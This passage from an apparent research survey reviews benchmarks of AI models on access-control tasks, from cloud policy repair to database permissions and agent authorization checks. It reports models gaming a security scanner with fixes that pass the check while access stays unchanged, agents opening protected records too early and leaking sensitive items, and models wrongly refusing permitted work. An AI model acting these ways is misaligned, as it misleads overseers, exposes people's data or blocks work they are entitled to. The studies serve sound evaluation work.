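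Human reviewers then examined the repairs for which Terraform could produce a plan of the resulting resources, comparing each plan with the original. Among 14 such repairs to real-world files, they judged that ten of Gemini's had cleared the finding without fixing the underlying problem. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were nine and eight. Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes", though they have no evidence that any model intended to deceive.

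According to the analysis, nine of Gemini's ten changes kept a wildcard that granted access to all resources. In one of these, the model split a storage policy into two statements, the first naming a specific resource and the second still containing the wildcard. The scanner checked where the wildcard appeared in the file, so rearranging the text was enough to pass the check.

These repairs were failed attempts to narrow the permit set. The researchers describe eight of the nine as leaving the effective permissions unchanged. The ninth reduced full control over identity settings to read-only access, still for every resource. None of the nine widened access, so a check that used the old policy as its ceiling would have passed them all, but a ceiling that ruled out the wildcard would have caught them. A verdict of "equivalent" would also have been a warning in eight cases, because a repair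 meant to remove access should make the policy less permissive.

The result is narrower than its headline rate of 71% suggests, because it rests on 14 cases per model and nearly all of Gemini's failures involved the same scanner rule. When the researchers supplied missing set-up files so that Terraform could process more of the real-world repairs, reviewers examined another 31 of Gemini's and found no deceptive fixes. All 23 of its reviewed repairs to files with deliberately planted defects were also sound. Nine of the ten deceptive fixes triggered new findings elsewhere in the scan, so a team that reran the full scan would have had some reason to look again. The prompt included the scanner's finding but did not state what access the file should allow. Alsaid and colleagues suggest that including the security goal might produce better repairs, but they did not test this.

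### Describing what a policy allows

A model has to work out what each policy allows to notice that a change widens access. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers tested this ability on 587 AWS policies. They asked a model to explain each policy in English, then asked it in a fresh conversation to rebuild the policy from the explanation alone. They used an SMT-style comparison to check whether the two versions allowed the same requests. Grok 3 did best, producing an equivalent policy in 93.7% of cases. Most of the other models built for step-by-step reasoning came close, but Claude scored only 36.0%. Models without such reasoning scored between 15.4% and 45.8%.

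The same models did much worse at predicting whether a policy would allow particular requests. The reasoning models were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time. Half the requests should have been allowed, so guessing would give about 50%. Grok 3 had the best score here too. A model may therefore translate each clause of a policy into English and back without working out what the clauses allow together, and such a model would have trouble recognizing that a change widens access. The rebuilding test doesn't show whether the rebuilt policies more often allowed too much or too little, because it counted both as the same kind of failure.

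The researchers' answer is to let a program determine what the policy allows and use the language model only to make the result readable. They call this approach neurosymbolic, because it joins a neural network to a method based on formal logic. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, works in four steps:

1. It converts the policy into an automaton, a kind of flowchart that reads a resource name character by character and accepts it if the policy allows access.
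2. It turns the automaton into a text pattern that describes the same names exactly. For the musician's policy this pattern has more than 4,000 characters.
3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrites the pattern in a shorter form. For the musician, it produced one pattern for the songs and one for the lyrics.
4. The tool measures how well the short pattern agrees with the exact one, and shows the exact one if the agreement is too low.

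The measure in the last step is the number of names that both patterns match, divided by the number that at least one of them matches. A score of 1 means that both match exactly the same names, up to the maximum length. Applied to whole policies, the same measure would give 1/4 for P and Q, and 0 for P and R. It gives the same number whichever policy comes first, so it can't distinguish a widening from a narrowing.

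PolicySummarizer avoids this problem by describing separately what the new policy adds and what it takes away. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a model on widening, but the program had already computed the exact answer and the model only had to simplify it. Of 340 usable descriptions of newly allowed resources, 298 were exactly right and 25 had little or no overlap with the correct answer, even though the researchers kept the best of five attempts. The tool's last step is meant to catch such errors. Without that step, an agent summarizing a change for a colleague could confidently misdescribe the new access.

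*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* presents a purely logical method that, without a language model, summarizes a policy as a short, readable list of statements about who has access. AWS uses this method in its IAM Access Analyzer service.

People also find policy changes difficult to judge. Vatsa and colleagues asked 41 graduate students and software engineers to compare two AWS policies that granted the same access in different words. Working from the raw policies, only 18 correctly answered that the change added no access, and 16 that it removed none. With PolicySummarizer's description, those numbers rose to 39 and 38. Everyone saw the raw policies first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although the researchers estimate that it can't explain most of it. Because the policies were equivalent, the task measured false alarms and doesn't show how often people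 miss a real widening.

### What a direct test would need

A good test of models could take its correct answers from a policy checker. The researcher would collect pairs of old and new policies, use the checker to find any requests that only the new policy allows, and ask the model whether the change widens access. The mix of cases affects how to interpret the model's score. Two thirds of the 520 altered policies that Vatsa and colleagues compared widened access, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 67% on them.

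A better test would use pairs of edits that look alike but have different effects. In one pair, the first edit might delete a prohibition that was blocking someone, and the second a prohibition that was blocking nobody. Other pairs should swap one group for another, as R does, or leave the policy alone and change only group membership or a file's location. The results should list missed widenings and false alarms separately, because users would soon ignore warnings from an agent that warned about every change.

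The model should also have to name a request that the change newly allows, so that a lucky guess of "yes" gets no credit. A program can check this answer by evaluating the request under both policies. But one valid example isn't enough when a change allows several new kinds of access. A model could name the marketing folder in policy Q and miss payroll, which matters more, so the test should include changes whose most serious consequence is not the most obvious one.

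A second part would test the model's advice. The agent at Meta gave the advice that exposed data while answering a technical question. The researcher would similarly describe an ordinary problem, such as Dana being unable to see her own pay, and ask the model for a solution without mentioning security. The researcher would then apply the recommended change to a copy of the system, list the requests it newly allows, and remove those needed to solve Dana's problem. If any remain, the advice widened access too far, and the researcher would record whether the model warned about it unprompted. Some problems should leave out a policy or membership list that affects the result, so that the correct response is to ask for it.

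## Deciding a single request when the rules are given

Several benchmarks give a model one person's permissions and one request, and the model must allow the request, allow part of it or refuse it. This is the easiest of the five tasks because the model doesn't have to find the rules or work out on whose behalf the request is made.

Part of a request can be allowable because people often ask for several things at once. If M is the set of separate requests in a message and sem(P) is the permit set, the correct answer is

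- full access if M ⊆ sem(P),
- refusal if M ∩ sem(P) = ∅,
- partial access otherwise.

If Dana asks for the staff handbook and the payroll file together, she should get the handbook only.

A model can make two kinds of mistake. A wrong disclosure allows something the policy denies, and a wrong refusal denies something the policy allows. Each has its own rate:

wrong disclosure rate = forbidden requests allowed / all forbidden requests

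wrong refusal rate = permitted requests refused / all permitted requests

Accuracy counts wrongly refused and wrongly allowed requests the same way. The invented firm's original table permits eight of its 18 requests, so a model that refused everything would be right 56% of the time, and one that allowed everything would be right 44% of the time. These scores are close, but the first model would stop all work and the second would let unauthorized people see the payroll.

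### What a decision can demand

OrgAccess, a benchmark from May 2025, covers 40 types of permission, and its examples show what can make a single decision hard. Some depend on scope, so the model has to know that a permission for the United States covers Texas even though the rule doesn't mention Texas. Others depend on a prerequisite, as when a new employee may use the staff directory but hasn't finished the security training that the permission requires. Numerical limits require arithmetic, as when an assistant who may approve budgets of up to $5,000 with a variance of $1,000 asks to approve $6,100.

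Requests are harder to decide when rules conflict. In one example, a supervisor has broad access to marketing, but a separate rule forbids updating the marketing strategy, and the prohibition takes precedence. In another, a project coordinator's own permissions forbid approving expenditures, but a manager has delegated approval of purchases under $5,000. According to the answer key, the delegated permission takes precedence, although the request would be denied under the deny-overrides convention that AWS and Cedar follow. Neither example includes a rule about precedence, so a model has to guess what the organization intended.

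### OrgAccess and its doubtful answer key

The benchmark has 70,000 items: 40,000 with one permission, 10,000 with three and 20,000 with five. Practitioners from several industries helped choose the permission types and their combinations. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* as evidence that even strong models like GPT-4.1 struggle when several access rules interact.

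The reported scores fall steeply. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three possible answers. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives an answer) with recall (how often it gives that answer when it should). A perfect score is 1.

| Model | One permission | Three permissions | Five permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72–0.86 | 0.61–0.68 | 0.25–0.27 |
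| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.81 | 0.64–0.68 | 0.24–0.28 |

The scores in the last column are too low to take at face value. If the three answers are equally common, picking one at random gives an F1 of about 0.33 on each. Random guessing also gives an accuracy of about a third, however common each answer is. On the items with five permissions, Mistral Small 3.1 was right 22% of the time and Gemma 3 4B 13%, both worse than random guessing.

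Models chose "partial" too often, according to the benchmark's error analysis, but that alone would not normally push a score so far below chance. Other possible causes are replies that the scoring program could not read and mistakes in the answer key. The benchmark's developers describe a choice among three decisions, scored with standard accuracy and F1, but they don't explain how they counted unreadable replies.

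There is good reason to doubt the answer key. Mistral Small 3.1 wrote most of the items and their expected answers, but when tested on the hardest items, it gave the expected answer only 22% of the time. The key could still be right, since writing an item can be easier than solving it if the writer starts from the answer. Experts rated the explanations for all 20,000 hard items, and the developers corrected or regenerated only about 750 (4%) as a result. Either the remaining answers are far more accurate than those the model gave when tested, or the reviewers missed many errors.

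Some of the published examples contain errors. In one, a recruitment contractor asks to update and publish a job description, which her permissions don't cover. The explanation ends with "the request must be rejected", but the expected answer is "partial". In another, an employee is allowed 50 calls an hour to a payment service and asks to fetch 75 transactions "in a single batch request". The expected answer is a refusal because the request is counted as 75 calls, although one batch could well be one call.

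The answer key is also inconsistent about the line between "partial" and "rejected". When a database administrator asks for one change that needs approval and one that doesn't, the correct answer is listed as "partial". When a benefits specialist asks for a forbidden salary update and a report she is allowed to produce, it is listed as "rejected". Both answers should be "partial" under the set definition above. A model that applied one consistent rule would lose points on one of these cases.

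The drop in scores from one permission to three is more believable, because the scores stay well above chance and the same models took both tests. The results on five permissions are weak evidence of what models can do.

### Database questions, where a program can check the answer

The correct decision is easier to establish when the request is a database query. In a text-to-SQL task, a model turns a question in English into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program can list every table and column the query uses and compare the list with the permissions of the person asking, so nobody has to interpret a vague category.

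Klisura and colleagues added permissions to two existing collections of such questions, Spider and BIRD. Each of their 233 databases has four roles. One role may read everything, another only some of the tables, a third only some of the columns in every table, and the last very little. A program labels each question "permit" or "deny" for each role. They then compared three ways of using a language model:

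- **Direct decision.** The model sees the question, the database's structure and the permissions, and either writes the query or replies "Access Denied".
- **Generator and verifier.** One model writes a query without considering permissions. Another lists the tables and columns in the query and decides whether the person may run it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train a model further on examples of permitted and denied questions.

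The verifier raised the combined F1 score for refusals in all eight comparisons in which the prompt contained no worked examples. Splitting that score into its parts gives a more mixed picture. These are the results for Spider, calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Model | Forbidden requests permitted: direct | With verifier | Refusals that were wrong: direct | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
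| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 8% | 13% | 24% | 10% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 42% | 12% | 7% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 16% | 36% | 9% |

For GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA, the verifier prevented many wrong disclosures but somewhat increased the share of mistaken refusals. It had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-R1, whose F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 even though it let through more forbidden requests. Choosing a system by F1 would therefore have made an organization's data less safe. The verifier's advantage also disappeared for GPT-4o-mini when the prompt included worked examples, and F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.78 on Spider and from 0.78 to 0.72 on BIRD.

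Splitting the job between a generator and a verifier also improved the queries. When GPT-4o-mini correctly permitted a Spider question, its query gave the right result 42% of the time in the direct setting and 68% with a verifier. The generator could focus on the SQL, and the verifier had a definite list of columns to check, whereas in the direct setting the model had to predict which columns the question would need.

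Longer policies made every method worse. On BIRD, the verifier's F1 fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones, and the fine-tuned Mistral model's fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Asking the models to reason before answering raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.09 on Spider. All these policies were clear and complete. Klisura and colleagues point out that real rules often overlap or leave gaps, and that their tests don't include temporary delegation.

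### Stronger models on a harder test

Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their benchmark adds roles to Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench. LiveSQLBench imitates company databases and includes requests to change data. A language model proposed most of the roles, such as "Sales Analyst", and four people with database expertise reviewed the roles for each of the 53 databases. Pairing every question with every role gave 21,502 items.

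One example shows why a model might miss a violation. A sales analyst who is allowed to read the sales table asks which departments have the highest average revenue per employee. This sounds like a question about sales, but answering it requires knowing each employee's department, which her role doesn't let her see.

The published rates divide both kinds of error by all items, which makes them hard to compare. On LiveSQLBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a violation rate of 13.3% and a wrong-refusal rate of 8.6%, but only 24% of the items were permitted. Claude therefore refused about 36% (8.6/24) of the requests it should have answered and committed violations on at most about 17% (13.3/76) of those it should have refused. The next table converts the other results in the same way. The figures are approximate because each round of testing paired every question with one random role.

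| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% / 4% | 16% / 2% | 23% / 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% / 6% | 12% / 5% | 17% / 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 4% / 4% | 14% / 4% | 35% / 25% |

In each cell, the first number is violations as a share of forbidden requests, and the second is wrong refusals as a share of permitted requests. The first is an upper estimate because it includes some violations on permitted requests, where the model's query used an unnecessary column.

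Small models specialized in SQL did far worse. Llama3-SQLCoder-8B hardly ever refused a request on Spider or BIRD, so it never refused one wrongly. Its violation rate was 50% on Spider and 66% on BIRD, close to the share of forbidden requests in each. Ordinary tests of SQL skill would not reveal this failure, because in them every user may see all the data.

### When a violation discloses nothing

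Besides wrong disclosures, Fei and Yang's violation rate includes cases where the model should have refused but wrote a query that uses only permitted columns. A database would run that query, so the sales analyst might receive average revenue per sale, presented as an answer to her question about departments. This would mislead her without revealing data she isn't allowed to see.

In an average round of 1,534 BIRD questions, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations. In only 69 of these, roughly 7% of the forbidden questions, it tried to use a real column that the role couldn't access. In 126, it used only permitted columns. For Snowflake-R1-7b, a specialized SQL model, well over half of the violations involved forbidden columns.

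Hiding forbidden columns from a model to stop it from naming them can increase violations. When Fei and Yang tried this on BIRD, GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 13% to 27%. Without a full description of the database, a model probably has trouble telling that a question depends on data the person isn't allowed to see, so it answers using the columns it can see. GPT-5-mini also guessed the names of hidden columns, and its attempts to use real but forbidden columns rose from 69 to 144 a round.

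Hiding the columns still reduced one serious kind of error, queries that break the rules and would return the correct answer if the database ran them. The non-reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 329 of these per round with the columns visible and 54 with them hidden. An organization that cares mainly about secrecy might accept more misleading answers in exchange, although the people who rely on those answers might not.

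Neither rate includes disclosure by inference. Someone who is allowed to see hourly wages and hours worked can calculate a salary, even if the salary column is off limits. Fei and Yang exclude such inferences because a policy written as a list of permitted columns doesn't forbid them.

### Does difficulty make models less careful?

Violation rates rise with the difficulty of the question. Fei and Yang suggest that models under a heavier load put writing a working query ahead of obeying the rules, but the BIRD data don't support this well for the strongest models. GPT-5's violation rate was 9.4% on simple questions and 13.3% on challenging ones. However, challenging questions use more columns, so more of them are forbidden to any given role. Llama3-SQLCoder refused almost nothing, so its violation rates of 61% and 81% on the same two groups give a fair estimate of how many requests were forbidden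 in each. As a share of forbidden requests, GPT-5's violations barely change, from about 15% to 16%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fall from 12% to 10%.

Answers clearly do get worse as the questions get harder. Of the BIRD questions it was supposed to answer, GPT-5 gave a correct and permitted answer to 69% of the simple ones and 37% of the challenging ones.

Fei and Yang also describe models that conclude they should refuse a request and then write a query anyway. In their printed example, Snowflake-R1-7b correctly reasons that marking audits as overdue requires changing the data, but then outputs a query that only reads it. The example doesn't show the model deciding to refuse, because the printed reasoning never mentions the role's permissions.

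In a small additional test of 298 items from five databases, roles could see only some rows of a table, such as those for one region. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated the access rules on fewer than 3% of all items and wrongly refused 9% to 10%. This is only a first indication that finer rules may make strong models too strict.

### Teaching refusal by training

Both database studies tried to improve smaller models by fine-tuning, and in both, the training worked best on data similar to the training set. Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Spider. On new Spider questions, it let through 7% of forbidden requests, and 6% of its refusals were wrong. On BIRD, those figures were 19% and 44%.

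Fei and Yang's fine-tuned models learned mainly to refuse. After training on Spider, Llama3-SQLCoder correctly refused 91% of forbidden Spider requests, up from almost none, but it also refused about 39% of permitted ones. Qwen2.5-14B, trained the same way and tested on LiveSQLBench, refused 89% of forbidden requests and about two thirds of permitted ones. It gave a correct, permitted answer to only 3.5% of the requests it should have answered. Counting only its wrong disclosures would make the training look successful.

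Adding worked examples to the prompt, half of them permitted requests and half forbidden, did not help any more reliably. On LiveSQLBench, the examples slightly improved Gemma 3 27B's performance, worsened that of DeepSeek V3.2's non-reasoning version, and left GPT-5-mini's about the same.

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, went further by training the organization's access rules into the model. The prompt names only the person's role, so the model must rely on its training to determine what that role may ask. They invented two organizations with 20 roles each. A chief executive supervises everyone directly in one, while the other has four department managers between the chief executive and the remaining staff. A manager may ask anything their subordinates may ask.

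One set of questions came from an existing collection, which was sorted into groups of similar wording that were then assigned to roles. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the other set to suit each role. Some of the trained models only decided whether to grant access, while others wrote a full answer or a refusal. On the first set, the most accurate model was ModernBERT Large, a small classifier, which wrongly granted 19% of forbidden requests and wrongly denied 5% of permitted ones. On the second, the most accurate was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only to decide on access, which wrongly granted 25% of forbidden requests and wrongly denied 2% of permitted ones.

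The average hides large differences between kinds of forbidden request:

| Who is asking | Correct refusals, ModernBERT Large, sorted questions | Correct refusals, Llama 3.1 8B, written questions |
|---|---|---|
| A real role without permission | 81% | 75% |
| A role that doesn't exist in the organization | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| A malformed role, such as "1..2" for "1.2" | 49% | 32% |

The near-perfect result for unknown roles is only partly reassuring, because a quarter of the training examples paired a question with a nonexistent role and a refusal. Models that wrote full answers were also less reliable on unknown roles. On the questions written for each role, Gemma 3 4B refused unknown roles only 76% of the time.

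Malformed roles are a better test of caution, because the model has no sound basis for granting access to a garbled role and should refuse under the default-deny convention. The two models in the table still accepted at least half of these requests. They seem to have treated "1..2" as close enough to "1.2". A conventional program that looked up the role in a list would find no match and refuse.

Models also made more wrong grants and more wrong denials overall when roles were written as numbers such as "1.2" than as titles such as "IT Department Manager", although models trained on numbers were better at rejecting malformed roles. Titles probably help because the model has already learned something about what an IT manager does, but that could mislead it in a firm where the title means something unusual.

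Almheiri and colleagues didn't test adding or changing a role after training. If the invented firm let support contractors read a new set of files, it would have to retrain a model trained on the old rules or update it some other way, and until then the model would keep applying those rules. A model that reads the permissions in its prompt can use the new rule once someone has added it there.

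## Data classification and need-to-know

An organization can use a list of permissions to decide a request without considering how sensitive the information is or why the person wants it. Organizations that care about sensitivity and purpose also use controls called classification, clearance and need-to-know.

A classification is a label on information that reflects how much harm its disclosure could do. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three levels for US national security information. "Confidential" applies where disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, "Secret" where it could cause serious damage, and "Top Secret" where it could cause exceptionally grave damage. If officials have significant doubt about which level applies, they must choose the lower one. Firms choose their own labels, such as public, internal and confidential,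 so "confidential" may be a firm's highest level even though it is the government's lowest.

A clearance is an organization's decision about which labels to trust a person with. Need-to-know depends on whether the person's current task requires the information, which is why Marek could not look up his neighbor in the earlier example. A US order on *Access to Classified Information* requires an employee to have both eligibility and a need-to-know before getting access. According to the IT Law Wiki, the employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the government can waive need-to-know for some people, including former presidents and historical researchers.

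Suppose the invented firm labels pay records confidential and has cleared Ines, its payroll manager, for confidential data. On Monday Marek complains about a wrong tax deduction, and Ines opens his pay record to correct it. On Tuesday she opens Dana's record because she is curious about what contractors earn. Her role and clearance cover both records, but only Monday's access had a task behind it, so Tuesday's breaks need-to-know. In symbols, person p may properly open document d when

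clearance(p) ≥ label(d), and some present task of p requires d.

Software can easily check the first condition but not the second. The firm could require an open support ticket for each record as evidence of a task, but tickets can be incomplete. To find the error in Marek's deduction, Ines might reasonably compare his record with that of a colleague the ticket doesn't mention.

### Levels and compartments

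With levels alone, anyone cleared for confidential data could read every confidential file in the firm. Compartments prevent this by dividing information by subject. Each label then has two parts, a level and a set of compartments, and so does each clearance. A person with level l and compartments C may read a document with level m and compartments D only if

l ≥ m and D ⊆ C.

Suppose Ines has the clearance (confidential, {payroll}) and Marek has (confidential, {customers}). Ines can read a pay record but not a confidential customer complaint, and the reverse is true for Marek, so neither clearance is higher than the other. The labels form what mathematicians call a lattice. Some pairs of labels can't be ranked, but any two have a lowest label that covers both. That label has the higher of the two levels and all the compartments of either.

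This gives a rule for agents that combine sources. If an agent writes a report from the pay record and the complaint, the report's label is (confidential, {payroll, customers}), and neither Ines nor Marek may read it. For the same reason, an agent that has read a confidential file may not copy its contents into an internal one. The executive order similarly requires people who summarize classified material to carry its markings into the new document.

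The lattice has two gaps. First, combining two public documents always produces a public label, even if together they reveal something that neither does alone, as hourly wages and hours worked reveal total pay. The executive order separately allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a new, sensitive connection. Second, membership in a compartment gives standing permission. Ines belongs to the payroll compartment on both Monday and Tuesday, so the lattice wouldn't stop her from opening payroll records on Tuesday out of curiosity.

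### Rules about flows of information

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, takes purpose and circumstances into account by judging each flow of information against the norms of its setting. It considers five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared (the "transmission principle"). It is appropriate for Ines to send Marek's salary to the bank so that it can pay him, but not to send the same figure to Dana, even though the sender, the subject and the type of information are the same.

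The theory suits agents because they often have permission to read far more than they should pass on. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 125 simulated office tasks, such as preparing a message to a manager or an outside partner. For each task, the agent could retrieve four items the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't get. In a negotiation, for example, the agent should not reveal the price at which its own side would walk away.

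| Model | Needed items passed on | Sensitive items leaked | Tasks with at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 11% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 9% | 21% |
| Grok-3 | 95% | 27% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 6% | 16% |

Of the nine models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Models that passed on more of the needed items also tended to leak more.

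The models leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to staff. GPT-4.1 leaked something in 43% of tasks with messages to superiors and 12% of those with messages to staff. The models may treat rank as a reason to share, which need-to-know rules out, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. GPT-5.2 wrote the items, simulated the office software and judged the leaks, so the scores depend heavily on one model. Its judgments agreed with human ones in 83% to 91% of cases.

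### Sensitivity rules in a mock company

People can disagree about who should learn what, so a stricter test gives the model an explicit rule. For *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) built a fictitious company with 45,233 employees by adding names, salaries, departments and supervisors to old census data. Only the employee, their supervisor and the human resources department may see an employee's record. Because the correct decision follows from this rule, the benchmark avoids the doubts about OrgAccess's answer key.

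For each of 10,500 questions, the model's prompt contained the rules, the identity of the person asking, the record in question and five other employees' records. The model had to give the requested fact or a fixed refusal sentence. The rules permitted half the questions and forbade the rest. The seven models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Permitted questions answered correctly | Forbidden questions refused | Forbidden questions leaked |
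|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 96% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| R1-Qwen (32B) | 95% | 35% | 55% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84% | 35% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98% | 24% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 48% | 10% | 71% |

GPT-4o mini leaked least, but mostly because it made other mistakes. It gave false information or a badly formatted reply to 48% of forbidden questions. Some of the badly formatted replies may have been safe refusals worded in a way the grading program didn't accept.

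Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. Llama 3.3 handled 97% of salary questions correctly but only 49% to 57% of questions on each of the other topics, where a model that answered every requester would score about 50%. GPT-4o handled 99.9% of salary questions correctly and 61% of questions about an employee's department. The company's rule protects both facts equally, but the models seem to have relied on a general sense that salaries are private and departments are not. Sensitive topics also trigger refusals in SudoBench, a benchmark about agents' authority. Leaking an employee's department would do little harm in most firms, but a model that relies on this general sense would also disclose harmless-looking facts that a particular firm has good reason to protect.

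Some questions included a false claim about who was asking. The scores on these questions are unreliable because Grok-2's success rate is 50% in the main results but 17% in the appendix.

In *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with small models, some of them newer. GPT-5 nano refused 51% of forbidden questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 29% and Llama 4 Scout 17%. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on about 31,000 correct answers from the earlier study. Its refusal rate on forbidden questions rose from 15% to 57%, but its score on a general reasoning test fell from 77% to 68%. These results don't show how the largest current models would perform.

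Even a model that always refused correctly couldn't keep every salary secret. Suppose there are G equally likely salary bands and a curious colleague guesses the right one with probability p. Fazlija and colleagues measure the colleague's advantage over blind guessing as

(p − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G).

With four bands, a colleague who guesses the right band 70% of the time from job titles alone has an advantage of 0.6 before asking the model anything.

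### When reading a record is the violation

In the mock company, the model received the confidential record with every question, so the test could only measure what the model disclosed. Ines's mistake on Tuesday was opening the record at all. The benchmark *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, November 2026) tests whether agents make this kind of mistake.

One of their tasks asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy says the agent may open the recipient's confidential bank record only after confirming that the recipient has passed verification. The agent has tools to look up the policy, the verification result and the bank record, and to make the payment. A careful agent reads the policy and then checks the verification before opening the bank record. If an agent instead requests the policy and the bank record at the same time and then finds that verification failed, it refuses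 to pay, but it has already read a record it had no right to see.

Zhao and Lin build two versions of each task, which they call worlds. The request, the tools and the policies are the same in both, and only the deciding fact differs, such as whether verification succeeded. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it looks up that fact. It passes the pair only if it

- does nothing forbidden in the unauthorized world, and
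- completes the work in the authorized world without doing anything forbidden there.

An agent that always refuses or always complies fails every pair. A program scores the runs from logs of what the agent did, so an agent can't pass by giving a good explanation.

The scoring counts a read as a violation only in the world where the condition for it is false. An agent that opens the bank record without checking is therefore not penalized if the recipient happens to be verified. But because the two worlds look identical at the start, an agent that doesn't check will normally commit a violation in the other one.

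Zhao and Lin argue that least privilege treats access beyond need as a violation in its own right, and that nobody can undo a read. On this view, an agent that reads bank details it didn't need and then refuses to pay should still be penalized, even though no person saw them. The read also creates a practical risk, because the details stay in the agent's context, and Fu and colleagues found in office tasks that agents often pass on sensitive material they have retrieved.

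Of the 100 tasks in the main set, 42 restrict what the agent may read. In 36 of these, the agent must first confirm a condition such as verification, approval or ownership. Only six involve need-to-know in the strict sense, because they forbid fetching more personal details than the purpose requires or opening an irrelevant sensitive record. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents check for permission before reading much more than it tests whether they can judge what a task requires.

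### Two opposite ways to fail

Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations, all at medium reasoning effort. The table shows the percentage of pairs that six of them passed, and how often each of the six refused or put off authorized work. The other five passed between 10.3% and 31.8% of all pairs.

| Model | All 100 tasks | 42 tasks with restricted reads | Other 58 tasks | Authorized work refused |
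|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 72.2% | 50.9% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 10.3% | 94.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.0% | 12.7% | 83.9% | 12.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1% | 58.7% | 35.2% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 16.7% | 34.9% | 39.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 1.6% | 19.5% | 32.2% |

Astra and Neon are statistically tied overall, but they would cause an organization very different problems. Neon never made a forbidden payment, change or disclosure in an unauthorized world. However, on tasks with restricted reads, it opened a protected record too early in 82% of those worlds, then refused the forbidden action every time. If Zhao and Lin had ignored such reads, Neon's overall score would have been 92.7% and Astra's 64.8%.

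Astra looked up the policy before acting in 93% of its runs and seldom read too early, but it often gave up on legitimate work. In more than half of its failures in authorized worlds, it refused because it hadn't reached the record that would have shown the request was allowed.

Across all 11 configurations, the violations in unauthorized worlds fall into three groups:

- 78.3% were premature reads, four fifths of them at the agent's very first step.
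- 12.4% were changes or disclosures that the agent made before it had enough evidence.
- 9.3% were wrong decisions after the agent had gathered enough evidence.

These shares partly reflect the mix of tasks. A set with fewer restricted reads would produce fewer premature reads, and the 12 oldest tasks, which restrict no reads, produced no premature reads.

### Knowing a rule and thinking of it in time

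An agent might open a record too early because it can't apply the rule, or because it doesn't consider that there might be one. Zhao and Lin ran a controlled experiment to separate these explanations. They wrote 24 new tasks, 12 with restricted reads and 12 without, and fixed them before running any model on them. Four models attempted each task three times in both worlds, under three conditions:

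1. The agent received only the request.
2. It also received a checklist of about 60 words, which named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm but not whether they held.
3. Instead of the checklist, it received the full policy and the records containing the deciding facts.

All four models passed every pair without restricted reads under all three conditions. On the 12 tasks with restricted reads, the checklist made a large difference:

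| Model | Request only | With checklist | With policy and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

With the checklist, the models still had to find the facts and decide what followed from them, and they almost always did so correctly. This shows that they could apply the rule on these tasks. They failed because they opened the record before finding out what rule governed it. Tests that put the rules in the prompt do not reveal this problem, because they tell the model which rule to consider.

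The experiment doesn't show that reminders would solve the problem in practice, because someone who already knew which conditions mattered had to write each checklist, and the models had failed to work that out. Zhao and Lin didn't try a general instruction such as "check authorization before opening anything", which an organization could add to every request. The third condition can't show whether the full policy would help more than a checklist on harder tasks, since the checklist had already brought scores close to 100%.

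The controlled set is also small. When Zhao and Lin corrected for multiple comparisons, only Doubao's improvement across the full 24 tasks remained statistically significant. The gains for Neon and Opus were large but came from a few tasks, and Astra had little room to improve.

The main set is larger, but after seeing how all 11 configurations had done, Zhao and Lin replaced five of its easiest tasks with five that none had passed. This lowered every score by one to five percentage points without changing the ranking. The main tasks are in Chinese, while the controlled ones are in English. Two security experts reviewed a sample, but Zhao and Lin do not report how closely the experts agreed.

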